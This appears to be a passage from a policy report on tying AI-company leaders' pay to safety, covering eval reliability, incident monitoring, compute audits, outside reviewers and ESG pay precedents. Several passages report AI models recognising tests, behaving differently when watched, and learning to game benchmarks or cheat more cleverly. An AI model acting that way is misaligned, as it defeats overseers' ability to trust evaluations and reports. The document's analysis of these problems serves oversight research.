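A board can also pay for work that it can recognise but not measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) analyses bonuses that depend on a supervisor's opinion. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers earned about half their pay from the number of items they produced and the rest from a bonus based on their supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation.

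Courts cannot enforce such bonuses, so an employer can save money by calling a good year a bad one. In Gibbons's version of the model, the employer keeps its promise only if the future profit from being trusted is worth at least as much as the bonus. Suppose an AI company has promised its head of safety $1 million for an excellent year, and keeping her trust adds $100,000 a year to its profits. If the company discounts future profits at 5% a year, her trust is worth $2 million today ($100,000 divided by 0.05), so the company pays. At 12%, her trust is worth only about $830,000, and the company would do better to break its promise. A company short of cash may discount future profits even more heavily.

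Baker and colleagues find that a formula can support this kind of promise or undermine it. If a formula makes the employment relationship more profitable, the company has more to lose by breaking its word. But if the formula is nearly perfect, the company can break its word and rely on the formula alone. They also suggest letting the employer decide afterwards how much weight to give a measured result. Directors who learned that the year's safety tests had been unusually easy could give a high score less weight.

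The directors of a large company are more likely to be too generous to the chief executive than too strict, because they rely on her for much of their information and usually want to keep her. Microsoft's directors, for example, gave Satya Nadella at least 140% in each of the three categories they judged. The certifiers in the sample contract should find it easier to be strict, because the chief executive cannot remove them.

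For a head of safety, it matters most who judges her work. Baker and colleagues note that workers may exploit their supervisor's biases by doing whatever the supervisor tends to like. If the chief executive decides the head of safety's bonus and is impatient to release a model, the head of safety has a financial reason to find fewer problems with it. A board committee or independent trustees would be better judges, provided they also talk to her staff.

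### Choosing a leader who leans the other way

Because the chief executive's job is hard to divide, a board might instead choose someone whose own priorities counteract the incentives in her pay. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides resources between two goals and knows more than the board about what those resources could achieve. The paper concludes that the board should choose a manager who cares more than the board does about the goal that is harder to measure, and reward her strongly for the goal it can measure well.

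Suppose a board wants 30% of its research computing power to go to safety, and expects growth-linked pay to lower a chief executive's allocation by ten percentage points. It should look for someone who would choose more than 30% if pay didn't affect her decision. According to Chaigneau and Sahuguet, it should also give her a smaller safety bonus than it would give a leader without that commitment, because her own priorities already lead her to put more into safety.

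They suggest that this could explain why companies with strong environmental and social commitments often pay their leaders very little for meeting them. Critics say those commitments are only for show, and some probably are. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which are sincere, because a company that chose a safety-minded leader and paid her in shares would have the same pay policy as one that paid its leader in shares because it didn't care about safety.

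The argument does not apply if the leader knows nothing important that the board doesn't, or if the board's measures are either useless or perfect. In those cases, the board should choose a leader who shares its priorities. The same is true if one of the measures shows exactly how she divided the resources. For example, if auditors could report precisely how much computing power went to safety, the board could pay her to keep to its preferred share and would no longer need a leader whose priorities differ from its own.

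A leader's convictions about safety also have to be strong enough to counteract her pay. Someone with $50 million of shares might only need to care slightly more about safety than the board does. A founder who gains $200 million from a 1% rise in the share price would need much stronger convictions, and the board cannot reduce her shareholding if her convictions are too weak.

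## Whether success at AI safety can be measured well enough to pay for

A board that chooses a leader for her convictions about safety will later want to know whether she is acting on them. It needs the same information to pay her a safety bonus or to dismiss her for carelessness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can supply this information yet. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but she was giving her own views. She writes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

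Goodhart's law also means that a measure used to set pay has to be better than one used only for research, because making AI safer is often the hardest way for a leader to improve the score.

### Years without a disaster

The simplest contract would pay a leader after five years if her company's models had caused no catastrophe. The public cares about that more than about any test score, and a company could hardly hide a failure. But catastrophes are so rare that even a reckless leader will probably get through five years without one.

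Suppose a company runs the same risk *p* of a disaster every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Its chance of *n* years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record excludes only the risks that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 45%, so five clean years exclude only yearly risks above about 45%.

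| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk the record cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A board that wanted to show that the risk was under 1% a year would therefore need about 300 clean years.

The bonus would also do little to make a leader careful. If she runs a 1% yearly risk of disaster, she has a 95% chance of collecting the bonus. If she cuts the risk to 0.1%, her chance rises to 99.5%. With a $10 million bonus, that tenfold reduction is worth about $440,000 to her on average. If the disaster would cause $50 trillion of harm, the same reduction is worth about $2.2 trillion to everyone else.

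The directors would also learn little about her from five years without a disaster. If they began by thinking it equally likely that she runs the 1% risk or the 0.1% risk, they should then put the chance that she runs the lower risk at 51%. They would learn far more from a disaster, after which they should be about 91% sure that she ran the higher risk, but by then the disaster would have cost $50 trillion.

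Even if six developers pool their records of five clean years each, the resulting 30 years cannot exclude a yearly risk of 9.5% per company. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but the models keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A company's safe record with last year's models might therefore be weak evidence that next year's will be safe.

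A contract should still include a no-disaster condition, because it stops a leader from collecting a safety award after a catastrophe, but the board shouldn't treat five years without a disaster as an achievement.

### Incident counts

Smaller failures happen more often than catastrophes, so a board can learn from them sooner. Suppose that one serious incident in 200 grows into a catastrophe. A company with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would then have about two serious incidents a year, and one with a 0.1% risk would have about one every five years. After five years, a board could tell the two companies apart, because the first would have had about ten incidents and the second about one. But nobody knows the real ratio, or whether the incidents people notice resemble the ones that would end in catastrophe.

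AI companies have started to publish some of the data needed to measure safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that a second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and that about 50 high-priority cases a week reached human reviewers. OpenAI promised in September to report regularly on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and began by disclosing six cases.

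A leader offered a bonus for halving the rate of blocked actions could earn it by training the agents to behave better, by loosening the monitor, or by giving the agents more routine work so that the same number of blocked actions makes up a smaller share of all actions. A bonus for halving the number of high-priority cases would be even easier to earn, because someone inside the company decides which cases are high priority.

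Even if companies report every incident they find, the counts can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that one company has 40 serious incidents and finds 90% of them, while another has 60 and finds half. The first reports 36 and the second reports 30. If fewer reported incidents mean a larger bonus, the leader of the more dangerous company gets the larger one. If she then buys a better monitor, her bonus will shrink because the company will find more of its incidents.

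A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for dangerous use. The company then retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological threats. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". If the leaders' pay had depended on those ratings, admitting the gap would have cost them money.

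Outsiders seldom have their own figures to check against. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

A board can partly solve this problem by deducting far more for hidden incidents than for reported ones, as in the sample contract. The leader would then lose money by weakening the monitor, as long as outsiders had a reasonable chance of finding the incidents it missed.

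### Safety test scores

Safety tests give directors a score before anyone gets hurt. Developers already run hundreds of these tests, for example by asking a model for help with a weapon or giving it a chance to cheat on a task. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned other developers in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" ("eval" is the industry's word for such a test). The company noted that even changing the order of the answer options can shift scores.

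It also gave an example of a score that rises as a model gets worse. If a test counts refusals to discuss suicide, a model that refuses every such question scores very well, even though it fails to help people who need it. Anthropic recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance, and testing whole conversations, because a model that responds well to the first message may give in by the fifth.

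An apparent improvement in safety can also be due to chance. Suppose that outside testers try 500 times to make a model misbehave and succeed 20 times one year and 15 times the next. The failure rate has fallen by a quarter, which might seem to justify a bonus, but even if the model had not changed, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in five. The testers could reduce this problem by making thousands of attempts.

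More attempts would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to give dozens of language models a single score each for general capability. They then compared those scores with the models' results on popular safety benchmarks. Results on many of the benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, closely followed general capability. A company could therefore release a more capable model that it already planned to build and present the higher benchmark scores as progress on safety.

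Other kinds of test did not have this flaw. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, did not simply improve with capability, and dangerous knowledge about weapons grew as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with capability, and design new ones that capability alone does not improve. In 2025 Ren and others released such a test, MASK, which separates honesty from knowledge. It uses neutral questions to establish a model's beliefs, then checks whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Larger models had more knowledge but were not more honest.

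A compensation committee could use this research to reward only safety gains beyond those expected from improved capability. If a safety score rose by ten points this year, and an improvement in capability as large as this year's usually comes with a rise of eight, the committee could reward only the extra two. The estimate of eight would be uncertain, so the committee might be paying for error in that estimate as much as for safety, but this would still be fairer than paying for all ten.

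No such correction is possible when a model recognises the test, a limitation Anthropic has admitted to investors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary secrecy, which a regulator can fix by making a company open its files. If a model behaves differently when tested, even a regulator with full access to its internal workings and training records cannot be sure what it will do elsewhere.

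Training against a test may make this worse. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Cotra likewise finds it hard to tell whether good results on alignment benchmarks show anything more than that the models learned to game them in training. A leader who tells her staff to keep training until the model passes may sincerely believe that she has earned her bonus, unlike one who knowingly hides an incident.

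### Computing power and other inputs

Directors who distrust measures of safety results could instead tie leaders' pay to the resources devoted to safety. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Anthropic devoted 6% of its research computing to safety in a sample week. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. The paper also includes a plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

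The 6% figure depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took up 20% of research computing, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 16% without any change in how the computing was used. A leader who knew which week the auditors would sample could also schedule the large safety experiments for that week. Because the figure leaves out staff, a company could meet a computing target while its safety team shrank.

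OpenAI made a larger promise in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received close to that share. By then the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

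The wording of OpenAI's promise would have caused trouble even if the company had kept it. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If its computing power had tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been only about 2% of the total two years later. A pay contract would have to specify what the 20% is a share of, in which period and according to whose records.

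Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the user, the purpose and the hours of chip time, so that auditors can sort the jobs into categories. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, auditors could confirm the cut in capability research in the paper's main example, from 66% of computing to 20%, but could not reliably confirm a rise in safety research from 6% to 10%.

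Publications are easier to count, but also easier to inflate. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* describes an analysis that used an AI model to estimate, from the title of each lab publication, how likely it was to be about safety. A leader with a target for the share of publications about safety could raise it by splitting one safety paper into three blog posts or asking for a different title. The analysis also compares Google DeepMind's index of papers with posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, and it notes that these are different kinds of list.

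Inputs are most useful when set as a minimum. Guaranteeing the safety team at least 10% of the chips protects it when a product launch is running late. Paying the chief executive more for each percentage point above 10% would only encourage her to run huge experiments that teach little.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

A company's published safety policy says what the company will do, so leaders' pay can be tied to whether they follow it. But the leaders who promise to follow the policy usually have a say in changing it, so they could weaken the standard that decides their pay.

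Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Critics objected that the new version dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time and calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Dario Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that kept every rule it wrote in 2023 would be following some that no longer make sense. But a leader whose bonus depended on keeping the policy could have supported the revision and then been paid for keeping the looser version.

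Most frontier safety policies are loose. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many of which came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, or would act "as appropriate", which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept a commitment. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what would count as breaking such a policy under California's SB 53.

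Even when a threshold is defined, someone may have to judge whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's policy includes a warning level for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning level. After reading METR's later findings, Cotra went further, saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research by the time of the August report. If a bonus had depended on staying below the threshold, the directors would have had to decide which threshold applied and whether the models had crossed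 it.

A numerical target might help, because it is harder to reword. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text before developers teach it to be an assistant. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Loss also measures only capability, so somebody would still have to decide whether the lab understands and can monitor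 its models well enough.

For pay, the best remedy is the sample contract's rule that a change to the company's policy counts only if independent certifiers approve it, and only from the following year. A leader could still persuade the company to weaken its policy, but she would earn nothing for following the weaker version in the meantime.

### Outside reviewers

Since so much depends on judgement, a board might ask someone outside the company to provide it. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is a good test of how that would work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave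 much less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A pay committee could easily misuse that verdict. If the leaders' safety bonus had depended on outside reviewers agreeing that the risk was low, they would have received all of it because their models were weak. A year later, with stronger models and the same safeguards, the verdict could change even though no one had become less careful. The committee would have to read the reasons for the verdict, which are difficult to turn into a percentage.

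The terms of the review also limited what it could establish. The review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, the company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second project, examining internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.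 That concern is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how reasonable or how convenient it is.

Anthropic has since given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Amodei compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR is too small, holds only authority that Anthropic can take away, and has close social ties to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the access but thought that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork.

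METR at least avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although companies have given it free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for access, which they grant at their discretion, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

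That dependence would be a bigger problem if the reviewers' opinion decided somebody's pay. A chief executive who expected a harsh verdict could invite a friendlier organisation next time. Her staff might also be less open with reviewers who could cost their boss $10 million. The trustees or certifiers should therefore choose the reviewers and guarantee their access for several years. Cotra's remedy would also help. If evaluators published their evidence along with their conclusions, other scientists could spot the lenient ones.

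Public safety indexes do not depend on access, but they mostly grade documents. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that in July 2025 two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, gave Anthropic the best marks in their rankings, a C+ and 35 out of 100 respectively. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, after scoring only half as much as Google DeepMind the previous October. Meta may have become much more careful in those nine months, but it could also have written a better policy. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. A leader with a bonus for her index score could get much of the way to that score by copying paragraphs, and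 they acknowledge that what a company documents may not match what it does.

### AGI as a sum of money

OpenAI and Microsoft have tried to define part of OpenAI's mission with a number. AGI is central to that mission, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached it. The two companies therefore needed to agree on when that had happened. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

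This definition suits a contract because accountants can measure profits, and the figure was reportedly tied to the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive under their profit caps. But it has hardly anything to do with benefiting humanity. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising or from a chatbot that lonely people cannot stop using, while giving away a cure for malaria would bring it no closer to AGI by this definition. A bonus for reaching "AGI" in that sense would reward a leader for growth.

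In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Even two well-advised businesses with so much money at stake decided that they needed people to judge whether that goal had been met.

### What would have happened without the company

All these measures describe what a company does, but the mission concerns the company's effect on the world. Measuring that effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the company, which nobody can observe.

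Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on that difference. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and others have to follow. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, he listed steps that had cost Anthropic money. It had the first of its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June so that selected partners could repair their computer systems first. Its biological safeguards are so strict that competitors advertise their looser ones. Calvin's list included Anthropic's $500 billion of computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy.

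Both lists can be accurate and still not show whether the world is safer. The Mythos delay lasted about four months. The public gained about one month of protection if a rival was going to release an equally capable model in March, but all four months if no rival could have done so before the summer. Anthropic's leaders would have shown the same restraint in both cases.

The company's effect on its rivals could easily outweigh everything it does itself. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth, more careful company is deciding whether to join them.

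| | Risk from each of the five | Risk from the sixth | Yearly risk to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sixth company never starts | 1% | None | 4.9% |
| It starts, and the others copy its safeguards | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| It starts, and the others hurry to keep up | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% |

The sixth company's own record is equally good in the last two rows, but in one it has cut the danger to the world by about a sixth, and in the other it has raised that danger by more than a fifth. An auditor who inspected only that company could not tell which had happened.

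People also disagree enormously about how large the initial risk is. Christiano thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that seemingly precise figures for catastrophe depend on assumptions that deserve much closer scrutiny, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. A board cannot pay a leader for reducing a risk when informed people cannot agree whether it was large to begin with.

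Comparing a company with its rivals removes the effects of luck and technical progress that they all share. But a leader who earns a bonus for being safer than her competitors loses money when she gives them her best safety research, which may be the most valuable thing she could do. Comparison is also too lenient when the whole industry is careless. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. If each company shows that its new model adds little danger because the others have one too, their leaders could all collect bonuses for a risk they created together.

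Researchers can more easily answer smaller questions, such as whether rivals adopted a safeguard after one company published it, or how many security flaws Anthropic's partners fixed during the Mythos delay. The answers would help directors judge whether the strategy is working, though they could never be combined into a single measure of what the company had done for humanity.

### What could go into a contract

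A leader's pay can reasonably depend on facts that an outsider can check within a year and that she cannot improve by hiding something. Most of these facts concern whether the company met its duties, such as finishing the required tests before each release, reporting serious incidents on time, giving evaluators the access it had promised them, and giving the safety team its guaranteed computing power. Meeting all of these duties would not show that she had made AI safer, so it makes more sense to take money away for a breach than to pay a bonus for compliance.

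| Evidence | Pay by formula | Board's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests completed, incidents reported on time, evaluators' access honoured | Yes, as deductions | Yes | Outsiders can check it soon afterwards |
| Computing power for safety | As a minimum only | Yes | Its definition is easy to stretch |
| Severity and number of incidents | No | Yes | Counts fall when detection gets worse |
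| Safety test scores | No | Yes | Models may recognise tests, and capability can raise scores |
| Outside reviews | No | Yes | The reasons matter more than the verdict |
| Years without a disaster | Only to cancel an award | Hardly | A clean record excludes only enormous risks |
| The company's own risk rating, or its place in an index | No | A little | Leaders can improve both by rewriting documents |
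| Profit as a sign that AI benefits humanity | No | No | It measures something else |
| Effect compared with a world without the company | No | Yes, roughly | Nobody can observe that world |

A board that accepted this table would keep the sample contract's gate for skipped tests but remove the 30% weights for incidents and outside tests. The certifiers would still read the incident reports and test results, but they would set one overall award and publish their reasons instead of multiplying a 50% score by a weight that nobody can justify.

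## What happened when other industries tied managers' pay to safety and social goals

Companies outside AI have tied managers' pay to safety and social goals for at least twenty years, and England once tied hospital managers' jobs to waiting times. Some of these schemes worked roughly as intended. Others paid nearly everyone nearly every year, and one formula produced an above-target safety score for a year in which eleven people died.

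### Goals that hardly anyone misses

Most of the research concerns environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as cutting carbon emissions, hiring more women or reducing injuries. In 2004, about 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, paid executives partly for meeting goals of this kind. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, found that 63% reported doing so in their 2023 filings. They also compared how often executives met the ESG goals and the financial goals in their annual bonuses.

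| Result | ESG goals (247 companies) | Financial goals (479 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded every goal | 76% | 44% |
| Missed some | 21% | 33% |
| Missed every goal | 2% | 22% |

Executives may have been better at meeting ESG goals, or the goals may have been easier. If the companies had really done well, their social and environmental ratings should have risen, but Badawi and Bartlett found no clear rise at companies that met every ESG goal. Shareholders were also more likely to vote against executive pay at those companies, but not at companies that met every financial goal. Ratings are a crude measure and shareholders vote against pay for many reasons, but easy goals seem the likelier explanation. In one year, Satya Nadella of Microsoft received 110% of the target amount for culture, diversity and sustainability, partly for carrying out layoffs with "a focus on dignity and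 respect for the impacted employees".

Companies also tied little pay to these goals. On average, the ESG part of the annual bonus affected 2.5% of a chief executive's yearly pay, or $500,000 for one paid $20 million. About one company in ten put ESG goals into its long-term share awards, where they affected nearly 7% of pay.

The proportions are similar in Europe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are ESG Metrics in Executive Compensation All Hat and No Cattle?* summarises research by Matthias Efing and three colleagues on 674 executives at 73 large companies between 2013 and 2020. By 2020, 60% of the executives had an ESG goal in their annual bonus, but such goals made up less than 5% of their performance pay. ESG goals with a weight fixed in advance explained 1% of the variation in bonuses, while other goals with fixed weights explained 87%. Heads of human resources were no more likely than chief executives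 to have a goal concerning the workforce, which would be surprising if the companies wanted to change how they treated their staff.

Outsiders can judge whether a goal was easy only if the company publishes enough about it. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined how 97 of the largest US companies paid their chief executives in 2020. Slightly more than half used ESG goals. The study checked whether each company had set a clear and objective goal, disclosed the result and given enough context to show how hard the goal was. Eighteen companies had a clear goal and nine disclosed a result, but only Exelon, an electricity company, passed all three tests. Microsoft, whose later security bonus also had no published threshold, passed none.

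The test of context is easy to underrate. Suppose a company promises equal numbers of men and women on its board and announces that it has succeeded. It may have appointed five women, or one man may have resigned from a board of five men and four women.

Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that ESG pay probably benefits executives most, because vague goals make it easy to raise their pay. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, an international study by Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), gives some reason to doubt this. Companies with ESG pay did not pay their chief executives unusually well, and they tended to have more independent directors. So the typical ESG bonus may be a weak incentive but not a disguised way to raise executives' pay.

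### Whether anything improved

The best evidence that ESG pay works concerns carbon emissions. Cohen and colleagues followed 4,395 listed companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. Simply having an ESG goal in the pay plan made no clear difference to a company's emissions, but direct emissions tended to fall when the plan named emissions specifically. Two of the three sets of ESG ratings also improved, while profits and share prices did not.

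Cohen and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so the result cannot arise just because the companies that adopted ESG pay were always cleaner. But something else may have changed at the same time as pay. Companies were more likely to adopt ESG pay after one of the three biggest asset managers had raised issues with them, and the same investors may have pressed them to cut emissions. Cohen and colleagues also warn that their results are not statistically strong.

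The small sums involved are another reason to doubt that pay caused the emissions cuts. Among companies with ESG pay, a 1% cut in emissions was associated with about 0.05% more salary and bonus. An executive with $5 million in salary and bonus would therefore have gained about $2,500, which seems unlikely to have changed a decision about a power station. Perhaps the goal mattered because managers learned from it what the board wanted, as Holmstrom suggests they can from performance indicators. Or perhaps boards had already decided to cut emissions when they added the goal.

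Emissions also have the advantage that companies can measure them fairly precisely. *Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) found that companies with explicit targets did better on easily measured goals, while implicit arrangements, in which the link to pay is less formal, had no effect on them. Implicit arrangements did work for goals that are hard to measure, such as community engagement, and could do better than explicit targets. This supports using formulas for the few things that outsiders can verify and the board's judgement for the rest.

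An article for ProMarket, an economics publication, argues that how companies redesign their financial incentives matters as much as whether they add ESG goals. It reports that executives' pay became less sensitive to financial results, with no matching change in near-term profits or share returns. If so, a board can follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for growth without an immediate cost to shareholders, though one could appear later.

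### The retreat from social goals

Many boards have since dropped some of these goals. Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*, found that more than three quarters of S&P 500 companies reported using ESG measures in their 2024 disclosures, up from two thirds in 2021. (Badawi and Bartlett's lower figure probably reflects a narrower definition.) But the share using diversity goals fell from 57% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, according to figures from the pay consultancy Farient Advisors reported by Kerber (2025) in *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*. Conservative activists and the Trump administration had pressed companies to abandon the diversity goals.

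*ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?* (proxypro, 2026) reports that in 2026 the largest companies removed sustainability goals from executive pay more often than any other category. Airbnb switched its executives' annual bonus to revenue growth and profit margins alone. Its executives had scored 100% in every category the year before, so the old goals can't have influenced them much.

The retreat is only partial. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, describe boards as more selective about non-financial measures. IR Impact's *Executive pay metrics in S&P 500 shift away from broad ESG criteria* (2026), which covers the same research, reports that such measures still determine about 30% of a typical S&P 500 annual bonus. They determine more than a third in energy and utilities, where safety and pollution are routine concerns. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, 62%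 used only non-financial measures in their 2025 bonuses, though at young companies these may be product-development milestones.

Boards have mostly moved towards pay measures that also matter to the business. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward managers for benefiting people outside the company, because those goals are the easiest to drop when political opinion or investors' preferences change. An AI company's safety bonus could be dropped in the same way if its board were free to change it every year.

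### Injury rates

Safety goals are a partial exception to the pattern of easy targets. Badawi and Bartlett found 59 companies that had missed at least one ESG goal, and just over half of them had missed one for safety. Most such goals used the recordable injury rate, as defined by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator. EOG Resources, an oil and gas company, gave ESG goals a 10% weight in its 2022 annual bonus. It met or beat its goals for emissions and oil spills but failed to improve on its average injury rate for the previous three years.

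A missed goal is an encouraging sign because it shows that the goal wasn't set so low that nobody could fail. Companies have to report injuries under a regulator's rules, so executives have less room to define injuries in a way that makes them look good. But people can still leave injuries out of the reports. A 2012 US Government Accountability Office report found little research on schemes that reward workers for low injury rates, and the experts it consulted warned that such rewards could discourage people from reporting injuries.

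Pressure for profit can also raise injury rates. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel (2017) found that injuries and illnesses were more common at US workplaces whose owners met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those whose owners missed them or beat them comfortably. The companies in the first group had increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. A small safety bonus may have to compete with a chief executive's wish to avoid narrowly missing a forecast.

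### Transocean's safety bonus

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people. Nine of them worked for Transocean, which owned the rig. The company later told shareholders that, by its own measures, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". When the US financial regulator asked for an explanation, Transocean (2011) described in a letter how it had reached that conclusion.

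Safety made up 25% of the annual bonus for Transocean's executives, divided equally between two measures. One was the recordable injury rate, which counts deaths, and injuries and illnesses that need more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The result was 0.74, slightly worse than the target of 0.73. The other was a severity rate that Transocean had devised, which scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone. An incident that might have required first aid scored 1, and one that might have killed someone scored 30. The managers responsible for a rig assigned the scores, and the company reviewed them. The result was 35.4, better than the target of 38.0.

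| Measure | Payout under the formula | Payout after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 95.2% | 0% |
| Severity rate | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety as a whole | 115% | 67.4% |

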